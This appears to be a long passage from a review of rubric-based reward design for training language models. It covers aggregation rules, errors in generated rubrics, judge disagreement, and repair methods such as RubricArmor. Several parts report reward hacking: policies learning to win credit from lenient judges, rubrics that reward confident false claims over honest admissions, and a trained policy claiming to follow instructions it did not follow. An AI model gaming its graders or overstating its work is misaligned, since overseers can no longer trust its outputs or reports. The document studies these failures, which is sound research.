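A short general rubric gives a policy fewer criteria to trade against each other. With four equal criteria, an answer that fails on correctness loses a quarter of the reward, and it can't recover the loss by mentioning fluids and thermometers. If one of the four is concision, extra material may even lower the reward. But the code usually adds up general criteria too, so a policy could still give up correctness to appear more complete. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not train a policy on a general rubric, and the mixed results across subjects are a reason not to assume that such a policy would have done better.

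The closest evidence comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix. The team added one fixed criterion to every medical checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Under the weighted sum, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, and raised coverage slightly. With the criterion added, appropriateness was 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 when the checklist was scored as a whole.

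This result weakens the claim that aggregation matters more than content, since adding one general sentence helped almost as much as regrouping the whole checklist. The team doesn't count the sentence as part of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria, so some of the gain may come from training on criteria close to those used in the test. That could also explain why two general criteria barely helped in *Eat Your Precision*, which measured overall preference.

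The added criterion mostly detects padding. The judge marked it unmet on 54% of the untrained model's answers, on 82% after the team added rubric terms to them, and on 57% after the team deleted the key sentence from them. For medical prompts, a developer could get most of the benefit by combining a prompt-specific checklist, one overall score and one general criterion, without regrouping anything.

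### Stricter rules and noisy verdicts

The strictest alternative to a sum gives no reward unless the answer meets every criterion. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with this rule and compared it with rewarding the fraction of criteria met. On their benchmark, the model trained with the strict reward scored 58.1%, and the model trained with the fractional reward scored 53.6%. The benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing rule to score answers, which favors the strict reward. But the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, scoring 64.4% compared with 56.4%.

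Other systems apply the rule to selected criteria. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any criterion written to prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same when an answer to a question about an image fails an essential criterion, so that extra detail can't make up for the failure.

Judge errors do more harm under strict rules. If a judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group has only a 43% chance of passing all eight checks. ProRubric partly avoids this by asking the judge for one verdict per group.

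Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that a strict rule can do worse than a sum. They were dealing with criteria that make sense only if another criterion holds. In the bicarbonate example, explaining why the first correction is only partial has little value if the answer recommends the full dose. Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of such prerequisites for each rubric and discounts a criterion when its prerequisite probably fails:

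q_i = p_i · Π (q_j + (1 − q_j)λ)

Here p_i is the judge's estimate that the answer meets criterion i, q_i is the estimate after the discount, and the product runs over the criterion's prerequisites j. The factor λ is the share of credit kept when a prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak link, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. If the judge gives the explanation 0.9 and the correct dose 0.1, a strong link cuts the credit for the explanation to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

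GEAR raised one policy's average score across medical, writing and legal benchmarks from 66.4 with a plain sum to 72.6, and another's from 66.6 to 73.9. A stricter version, which removed all credit whenever a prerequisite failed, scored 64.0 and 64.1, below the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it removed deserved credit when the judge wrongly marked a prerequisite as failed.

Keeping the sum but writing the prerequisites into the criteria achieved more than half of GEAR's gain, so part of the problem was how the criteria were worded. These benchmarks use prompt-specific criteria, and a higher score on them doesn't rule out the loss of appropriateness seen in the medical experiment. GEAR also can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. A general rubric could use the same method with less work, since a developer would need to draw only one graph. That graph could, for example,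 make "practical and helpful" depend on "correct".

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Some judges return a degree of confidence for each criterion instead of a yes or no. A criterion's influence then depends on both its weight and how much the judge's confidence rises when an answer meets it. If confidence rises by 0.8 on average for one criterion and by 0.2 for another, the first has four times the influence at the same weight. "Mentions fluids" is probably easier to judge confidently than "conveys the right urgency", so this effect could favor the criterion that is easier to meet.

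Removing the imbalance isn't a reliable fix, though. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the scores using the true labels, and the share of answer groups that a judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the noise in criteria that the judge is unsure about. Limiting extreme score differences worked better. But Fan, Wu and colleagues count a ranking as correct when the answer that meets more criteria comes first, an assumption that compensation calls into question.

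Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria as exam questions and estimate the overall quality z that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures. The chance of meeting criterion j is

P(pass) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A small network predicts both values from the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The estimate of z becomes the reward, so two answers with equal points can earn different rewards.

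Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this reward than with a weighted sum. Two other models did about equally well with either reward, and each comparison had only one training run. Typical answers were shorter with this reward for every combination of model and dataset. But meeting one more criterion always raises the reward, so an answer can still make up for a missed decision by meeting enough easy criteria. The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as overall quality rises. That assumption fails when a rubric rewards both coverage and concision and the policy improves one at the expense of the other.

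## Wrong and badly written criteria

Changing how points are added up cannot fix wrong criteria. Experts rarely write the prompt-specific rubrics for a large training run, because the work is slow and expensive, so most errors come from the model that writes the rubrics. It may leave out an important constraint, invent a requirement, state something false, repeat a criterion in different words, or word one so loosely that a wrong answer meets it.

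### Errors in real rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a generated rubric that misses a constraint and invents requirements. A user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB, a database system, and handles "all the cases". Handling every case isn't realistic, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular code library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

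One answer contains a partial converter but claims to handle everything. The other explains that full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The honest answer scores higher under the human rubric, but the generated rubric rejects it as incomplete and accepts the false claim. The honest answer may not have been much use either, since the paper elsewhere describes what appears to be the same pair and says that this answer's code compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments. Even so, a policy trained on the generated rubric would learn to claim more than its code can do.

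The same thing happens with the question "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

A criterion can also be false. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models documents and asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, so they supported no figure. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet nevertheless gave full credit for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents supported no estimate, scored 36.

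Sometimes a rubric copies a mistake from the prompt. The boric acid question in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset is about how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric gives 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

Three criteria in their bicarbonate rubric largely reward the same multiplication: applying the formula (five points), showing the steps (three), and using the patient's data accurately (three). Together they make up half of the rubric's 22 positive points.

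Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, detect redundancy from the judge's verdicts. They count two criteria as redundant if both get the same verdict on every sampled answer. For criterion i in a rubric with K criteria, the redundancy score is

u_i = (number of other criteria with the same verdicts as i) / K

This catches paraphrased criteria, but it also counts two unrelated criteria as redundant if every sampled answer happens to meet both.

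The convergence criterion in *RubricArmor* is loosely worded because it requires a definition without giving the correct one. A judge that knows the subject might still reject a wrong definition, but the criterion doesn't require it to.

### Generated and human criteria on RubricBench

RubricBench, published in March 2026, measures how much these errors matter for choosing the better of two answers. It has 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs with complex instructions, flawed reasoning, or a worse answer that looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

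The team then tested judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, and with the human rubric.

| Judge (accuracy, %) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with generated ones. The paper describes the gap as 27%, but this is a difference in percentage points. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, which is a gain of 27.1 points, or 47% in relative terms.

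The main problem was the generated rubrics, not the judges. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-written ones. The gap was widest on safety, where generated rubrics gave accuracies of 25% to 39% and human-written rubrics gave 89% to 95%. When a user asks for something the model should refuse, a generated rubric may list the requested details as criteria and so penalize the refusal.

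However, these pairs were selected for their misleading answers, and without a rubric DeepSeek did worse than guessing on them. The gap between human and generated rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

### How many criteria are missing or invented

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Of five methods for generating rubrics, the best started from broad criteria that people had chosen, and it recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. The others recovered between 26% and 48%. For three of the methods, more than 70% of the generated criteria were "hallucinated", meaning that they matched no human criterion.

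That figure overstates the problem. A Qwen model decided which criteria matched, and it accepted a match only if both criteria checked the same constraint and would pass or fail essentially the same answers. A sound criterion that the annotators had left out therefore counts as invented, as does a broader version of one they included. Most of a general rubric would therefore count as invented too.

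Long rubrics are also bound to have a high rate of unmatched criteria. If a generated rubric has 15 criteria and the human one has five, 10 of the 15 (67%) will be unmatched even if each human criterion has its own match. The method with the shortest rubrics, at 4.4 criteria on average, had the lowest rate, 54.1%.

A separate test gives a better estimate of how many criteria are irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones.

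The missing criteria probably did more harm. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, but only 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

*ImpossibleRubrics* measures something closer to how a model would exploit a rubric in training. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks with pressure to reach a conclusion the evidence couldn't support. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the rubric to grade this answer and a prepared honest one. A rubric failed if Opus 5's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5 judged that its own answer broke the task's written rules for honesty.

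Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them. These rates are rough because they depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that applied the honesty rules, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol.

### One rubric, several judges

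The model that writes a rubric is usually not the one that applies it, and the two may interpret the same words differently. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models each wrote a general rubric for a whole task, such as continuing a conversation or summarizing biomedical papers, rather than a separate rubric for each prompt.

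Models applied their own rubrics fairly consistently. Their scores with and without worked examples in the prompt usually agreed 70% to 90% of the time. The team then had several models apply a rubric written by GPT-4o or Llama to the same outputs, and used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely their scores agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

For dialogue, the judges agreed well on Llama's criteria, from 0.73 to 0.81, while agreement on GPT-4o's varied more, from 0.40 to 0.78. For biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 on every criterion. Llama had a "coherence" criterion for both tasks, with agreement of 0.79 for dialogue and 0.05 for biomedical summaries.

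In the dialogue results, models diverged on the specialized task but mostly agreed on the everyday one. Siro and colleagues' conclusion that evaluation is consistent within models but fragmented across them is therefore too broad. The test also compared how different models apply the same criteria, so it doesn't show that they write different ones. Still, a criterion in a general rubric that anyone can read and approve may give nearly unrelated scores when different models apply it in a technical field.

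### What better rubrics add in training

Gunjal and colleagues also tested in their runs on HealthBench conversations how much it matters who writes the rubric. All the rubrics below were prompt-specific, and the judge gave each answer one overall rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
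| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9 |

The human rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than model-written rubrics written without a reference, and 1.1 points lower than those written with one. Both differences could be chance, since repeated runs of the same recipe can vary that much. The human rubrics should also have had an advantage, because HealthBench's test criteria come from the same group of physicians. The only clear result is that every kind of rubric scored at least eight points higher than no rubric.

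The choice of model to write the rubrics made a similarly small difference. When six models each wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, almost the same as the score with physicians' rubrics, while those from the smallest model, with seven billion parameters, led to 31.9%.

On RubricBench, human rubrics were worth more than 20 points. Several differences between the two tests could explain this:

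- RubricBench consists of pairs chosen to mislead a judge. A policy in training learns from thousands of groups of ordinary answers, and a rubric can rank most of those correctly even if it would fail on the hardest pairs.
- RubricBench's generated rubrics came from the instruction alone. The fairest comparison in training is therefore with the rubrics written without reference answers, where the human advantage was 2.8 points. A good reference answer seems to supply much of what the human authors knew.
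- In training, the judge gave an overall rating, so it could partly discount a poor criterion.
- HealthBench mostly rewards what an answer contains, and might not detect that a policy had learned to make unsupported claims or comply with requests it should refuse.

Nobody has trained policies on both kinds of rubric for prompts like RubricBench's, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes. But the training result shows that even a quite incomplete rubric can improve a policy.

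### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this by attacking each rubric:

1. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the fault is real and serious.
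3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the faulty answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the sound criteria are intact.

This repeats until several rounds in a row bring no change, up to a maximum of seven rounds. The repair added a check on the missing fact for the answer that placed Paris in Asia. In the convergence example, it wrote the correct meaning into the criterion.

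On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

Repair helped much more when the attacking model wrote an actual faulty answer. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair. The gain also depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

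Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by little:

| Rubrics used in training (length-corrected AlpacaEval, %) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Written directly from the prompt | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| Best competing method | 22.8 | 32.4 | 42.2 |
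| RubricArmor | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

The consistency across measures is more convincing than any single margin. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.7 points over direct rubrics, which could easily be noise.

Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about faulty answers. The team measured how closely each stage's rubrics matched expert rubrics in ranking answers. The average rank correlation was 0.364 for the best first draft, 0.408 after one round of adding and removing criteria, and 0.428 after two. The largest single improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388, came when a model wrote deliberately weak answers and turned the faults the rubric had missed into new criteria.

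Removing criteria also helped. Rubricon drops a criterion if a weaker model's answers meet it clearly more often than a stronger model's, or if an evasive answer could meet it. In the first round, this cut the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7 and raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.408. But the comparison assumes that the stronger model writes better answers. If it also writes longer ones, Rubricon would keep a criterion that rewards unnecessary detail.

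Qwen3.5-9B scored 3.2 points (4.5%) higher on HealthBench when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than when trained with rubrics from Shen and colleagues' refinement method (95% confidence interval, 2.1 to 4.3 points). The interval accounts for the choice of the 500 test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

Repairing rubrics has not closed the gap with human rubrics on RubricBench. Rubricon's rubrics matched people's preferences in 59.8% of cases, compared with 59.3% for the best alternative. These figures leave out pairs with nearly equal scores and come from a different judge, so they aren't directly comparable with the 73% to 85% for human rubrics, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. Finding faults in answers may not help much when the models that write, attack and review the rubric all treat an impossible request as if it could be met.

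Rubrics written by people need checking too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague or hedged and set inconsistent standards for numerical precision.

Both methods need many model calls for every prompt. A developer could attack a general rubric once, using a wide range of prompts, and spend far more effort on it, but neither team tried this.

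### Scattered errors and shared habits

Since a wrong dose in one rubric affects only one question, errors in prompt-specific rubrics should partly cancel out over a training run. How far they do depends on how similar they are. Suppose the error in the reward has standard deviation σ on each prompt, and the errors on any two prompts have correlation ρ. Over N prompts, the average error has variance

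σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 10,000 prompts and uncorrelated errors, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 1% of σ. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is only 0.1, it stays at about 32% of σ no matter how many prompts are added. A faulty criterion in a general rubric is close to the case ρ = 1. This arithmetic covers only what the policy learns across prompts. A criterion that gives the wrong dose can still teach the policy that dose for that question, even if the error averages out across prompts.

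There is some evidence that a writer's errors vary between attempts at the same task. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 difficult tasks. On 27 tasks, some of the rubrics failed and others did not. On the other 18, either all six failed or none did. If every rubric had independently had the same 63% chance of failing, only about three tasks would have had such uniform results. Chance therefore plays a large part, but the model fails every time on some tasks and never on others.

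*GenRubric* relies on this variation. It treats several rubrics for one prompt as partial, noisy views of what a good answer needs, and rewards a rubric if an answer written to satisfy it also scores well on the others. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model's rankings of answers matched those from expert rubrics slightly better than GPT-5.2's did (0.453 against 0.434). But Chen and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on about 207,000 examples, so the result can't be attributed entirely to rewarding agreement between rubrics. Rewarding agreement would also reinforce any mistake that all the rubrics share.

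RubricBench suggests that shared mistakes are common. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash's almost unchanged, at around 57%. If a model's omissions were mostly random, more samples should eventually supply what was missing.

A policy can also learn the same habit from errors that are worded differently. The rubrics for the SQL converter, the savings question and ivermectin have no criterion in common, yet all three reward a definite answer over an honest statement of what is missing. If thousands of rubrics did this, a policy could learn the habit from them, and correcting one rubric would hardly change it. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests only for this kind of error, so it can't show how common it is among all the errors that models make.

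The evidence on general rubrics is thinner. Qin and colleagues also tested a fixed rubric that favoured decisive answers, and it failed on 64% of the 45 hard tasks. A single bad criterion in a general rubric can therefore cause failures on many prompts. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed more often than this, but the comparison is unfair to the models because the team had chosen these tasks because other generated rubrics failed on them. Rubrics that followed each task's honesty rules never failed, partly because the same rules decided what counted as a failure.

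Errors in a general rubric may be easier to find because it is shorter, but none of these studies timed reviewers or counted the errors they caught. One edit can fix a general rubric for every prompt, since all prompts share it. But developers can also edit the instructions for writing prompt-specific rubrics. When Qin and colleagues told the models writing the rubrics to reward faithful use of the evidence, failures on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 is clearly larger than chance would explain, and that is no longer clear after correcting for the three comparisons. To find out whether errors scattered across prompt-specific rubrics do less harm in training than errors in a general one, researchers would have to plant the same known error in both kinds of rubric and see what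 the policy learns.

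## Whether specific criteria are easier to grade correctly

A correct criterion helps only if the judge applies it correctly. Advocates of specific criteria expect fewer mistakes because the judge only has to find a stated fact, as in the bicarbonate example. If they are right, specific criteria should help weak judges most. But some developers tell the model that writes the rubrics to leave facts out.

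### Two opposite instructions for writing criteria

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) forbids abstract criteria that depend on the judge's own knowledge. It calls for "constitutive" criteria, which a judge can apply using only the criterion and the answer. One example requires the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A criterion that only required a scientifically accurate explanation would be "presupposing", because the judge would have to know which explanation is accurate.

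*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bars criteria that mention concrete facts, names, events or topics, almost exactly the kind that Zhang and colleagues require. The only exceptions are "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. To write the other criteria, a model compares a better and a worse answer to the prompt. It may note a specific difference, such as that the better answer correctly calls Zeus a myth, but it must then turn that difference into a principle that holds in any subject.

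OpenRubrics includes a rubric for a prompt that asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric has three hard rules and five principles. Although it was written for a single prompt, its principles, such as original expressions, a consistent tone and no unnecessary elaboration, would suit almost any piece of creative writing.

Liu and colleagues want criteria that work for any answer to the prompt, including answers unlike the two that the model compared. A fact that separates those two may be incidental, and another good answer could leave it out. Their finished rubric writer is a small model that is given only the prompt, so it would probably get some facts wrong if it had to name them. Zhang and colleagues worry more that the judge lacks the knowledge to grade correctly. Their rubric writer is given a stronger model's answer, which it can draw facts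 from.

Concrete criteria also need a prompt that makes clear what a good answer contains, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite vague prompts before writing any criteria. In one careless rewrite, a model narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels to the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sample answers failed all six of the resulting criteria, which required details such as the exact figure. A judge can easily check for that figure, but the policy learns nothing from a criterion that every answer fails. A more careful rewrite, based on key points from stronger models' answers, described a powerlifter with an unusually high reading, and 10 of the 13 resulting criteria separated the answers.

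### What the two designs achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges apply concrete criteria more consistently by comparing four judges' verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. But there were 5,327 constitutive cases and only 59 presupposing ones, so chance could explain the difference. All four judges agreed less with Claude on the presupposing criteria, but they graded the same 59 cases, so their results are not independent. Siro and colleagues found low agreement on general criteria for biomedical summaries, which also suggests that judges apply concrete criteria more consistently.

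Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. People checked 100 verdicts from Qwen3-235B, the judge used in training, and disagreed with 17. In 16 of the 17, the judge had given credit the answer didn't deserve, which is the kind of mistake a policy can exploit.

Training with QUBRIC, which rewrites the training prompts, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score from 71.0 to 68.6. The gain therefore depended on rewriting the prompts, and the experiment doesn't show how much concretely worded criteria would help on their own.

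Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics and another to choose between two answers. Together, the two copies picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% when the original Qwen3-8B did both tasks. Liu and colleagues then used the fine-tuned copies' choices to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The trained model scored slightly higher than Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist-trained model on IFEval (79.5 against 78.6), slightly lower on InFoBench (83.0 against 84.1), and clearly higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval (41.3 against 37.1).

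Some of the gains on instruction following could come from the hard rules, which are concrete, rather than from the abstract principles. The OpenRubrics judge is instructed to start with the most important requirement that it can check objectively. In the character example, this was the paragraph limit, which one answer broke.

The judge also compares answers side by side, which probably makes "original expressions" easier to apply than it would be to a single answer. Liu and Wang, who had both worked on OpenRubrics, tested pairwise rubric-based judges with GRPO in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). Training with the most accurate judge produced a policy that claimed to have followed the instructions but scored below the untrained model on IFEval.

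Their new judge scores each answer separately and can run a program to check whether the answer stays within a word limit or contains a forbidden term. Language models often get such checks wrong when they only read the text, so even a concrete criterion can be hard to grade. In the judge's training data, 58.9% of the examples included a program.

Neither QUBRIC nor OpenRubrics tested the other's instruction with its own prompts and judge. Their results show that both designs can improve a policy, but not which leads to fewer wrong verdicts.

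### Tests with smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with four judges. Each judge gave answers an overall rating, either with a prompt-specific rubric or with no rubric. The table shows how the trained policies scored.

| Judge during training | No rubric (%) | Specific rubrics (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0 | 26.7 | +4.7 |
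| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9 | 25.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4 | 26.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | +2.6 |

Specific rubrics helped the smallest judge most, but the benefit didn't shrink steadily as the judges got bigger. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o-mini gained 2.6 points. Only the smallest judge's result in the table suggests that weak judges benefit more.

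The baseline in this comparison was also no rubric, rather than a general one. A general rubric might have helped the smallest judge just as much by reminding it to look for errors and omissions. Gunjal and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini as the judge when they trained with their four general criteria, so nobody knows how well those criteria would work with a weaker judge.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping their rubrics fixed. Before training, the model scored 68.6 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. It scored 71.9 after training with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 71.2 with the much larger Qwen3-235B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies a given rubric.

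That conclusion may be premature, because the training lasted only 60 steps, and a run that short could easily miss the harm a weak judge does. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used about as many prompts per step, the policies trained with a weak and a strong judge had nearly identical HealthBench scores at step 50 (24.45% and 24.47%) but were 3.9 points apart by step 450. Zhang and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with abstract criteria, so their results don't show whether concrete criteria made the smaller judge good enough.

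One study compared general and specific criteria under a single judge when training a shopping assistant. One measure of helpfulness was 58.7 with general rubrics alone, 67.6 with specific rubrics alone and 67.8 with both. The researchers attribute the gap to the model already meeting many of the general criteria before training. If so, the general rubrics did worse because they separated the answers poorly, and the result is little evidence of whether the judge graded the general criteria less accurately.

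The specific rubrics also increased two kinds of error. The share of duplicate recommendations was 13.2%, up from 2.8% for a model trained only on rewards that a program can check, and the share of invented product identifiers was 29.5%, up from 11.3%. Adding five general criteria aimed at these errors lowered the rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, and average helpfulness fell by less than a point.

### How policies exploit wrong verdicts

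A weak judge can make many errors even when it grades with specific rubrics. The best evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. Criteria that require a specific claim carry about half the weight in their medical rubrics, but on the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini still disagreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% in both subjects.

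To see whether the policy learns to exploit these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues test it every 25 steps. They look only at criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three stronger judges reject:

exploitation rate = (Σ w·N·J) / (Σ w·N)

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three stronger judges reject it. If a policy gains ten points of new credit and all three stronger judges reject four of those points, the rate is 40%.

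| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase is more informative than the starting level. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts about 10% of the medical criteria, and the untrained policy meets only about a quarter of them, so roughly a third of the credit GPT-4o-mini gives would be wrong even if the policy had learned nothing. That can't explain the rise to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrong credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

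A policy with a high exploitation rate can still be better than it was before training. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, its score from the stronger judges rose from 24.6% to 37.9%, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200 and ended at 27.7%.

These figures depend on the stronger judges being right. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, their unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts' rejections. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge is not far behind by this measure, but training can magnify a small difference because the policy learns to produce the answers the judge gets wrong.

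### Three kinds of wrong verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why each of 53,447 criteria was wrongly credited, then sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates each type with the bicarbonate question.

| Type of error | Share of cases | What the judge does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement with several parts | Credits the steps to 780 mEq although the answer never mentions the safer dose |
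| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | Credits an explanation for partial correction because the answer recommends a small dose |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or a general match of topic | Credits "give bicarbonate cautiously" as a recommendation of 150 mEq |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges. They also barely changed between subjects or during training. As training went on, the policy apparently produced more answers that came close to meeting a criterion, rather than new kinds of trick.

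Better wording could prevent some of these errors. Splitting a criterion into single requirements, as Zhang and colleagues do, prevents the judge from passing a response that meets only part of a compound criterion. Splitting helps less with the other two types of error, which together make up almost two thirds of the cases. For example, a judge that accepts "give bicarbonate cautiously" has ignored a number that was already in the criterion.

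Judges may be just as lenient with a general criterion, but the leniency is harder to notice. If a judge accepts an answer as "practical and genuinely helpful" when it recommends caution but gives no dose, it is hard to prove the judge wrong. A concrete criterion that requires a dose at least makes the mistake easier to find, because another judge can check whether the answer gives one.

### A warning signal that needs no judge

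Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every test. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how far the policy, without seeing the rubric, has come to write as it would with the rubric in front of it:

1. The policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The team does this for 300 prompts.
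2. The same policy then calculates how probable each answer is, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
3. The gap is the average difference, Δ = ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric), where ℓ is the mean log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the rubric is visible. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. The answers make a good target, since even the untrained seven-billion-parameter model scored 75% on the medical rubrics when it could read them. Training with the weak judge never raised the model's score above 38% when it couldn't see the rubric.

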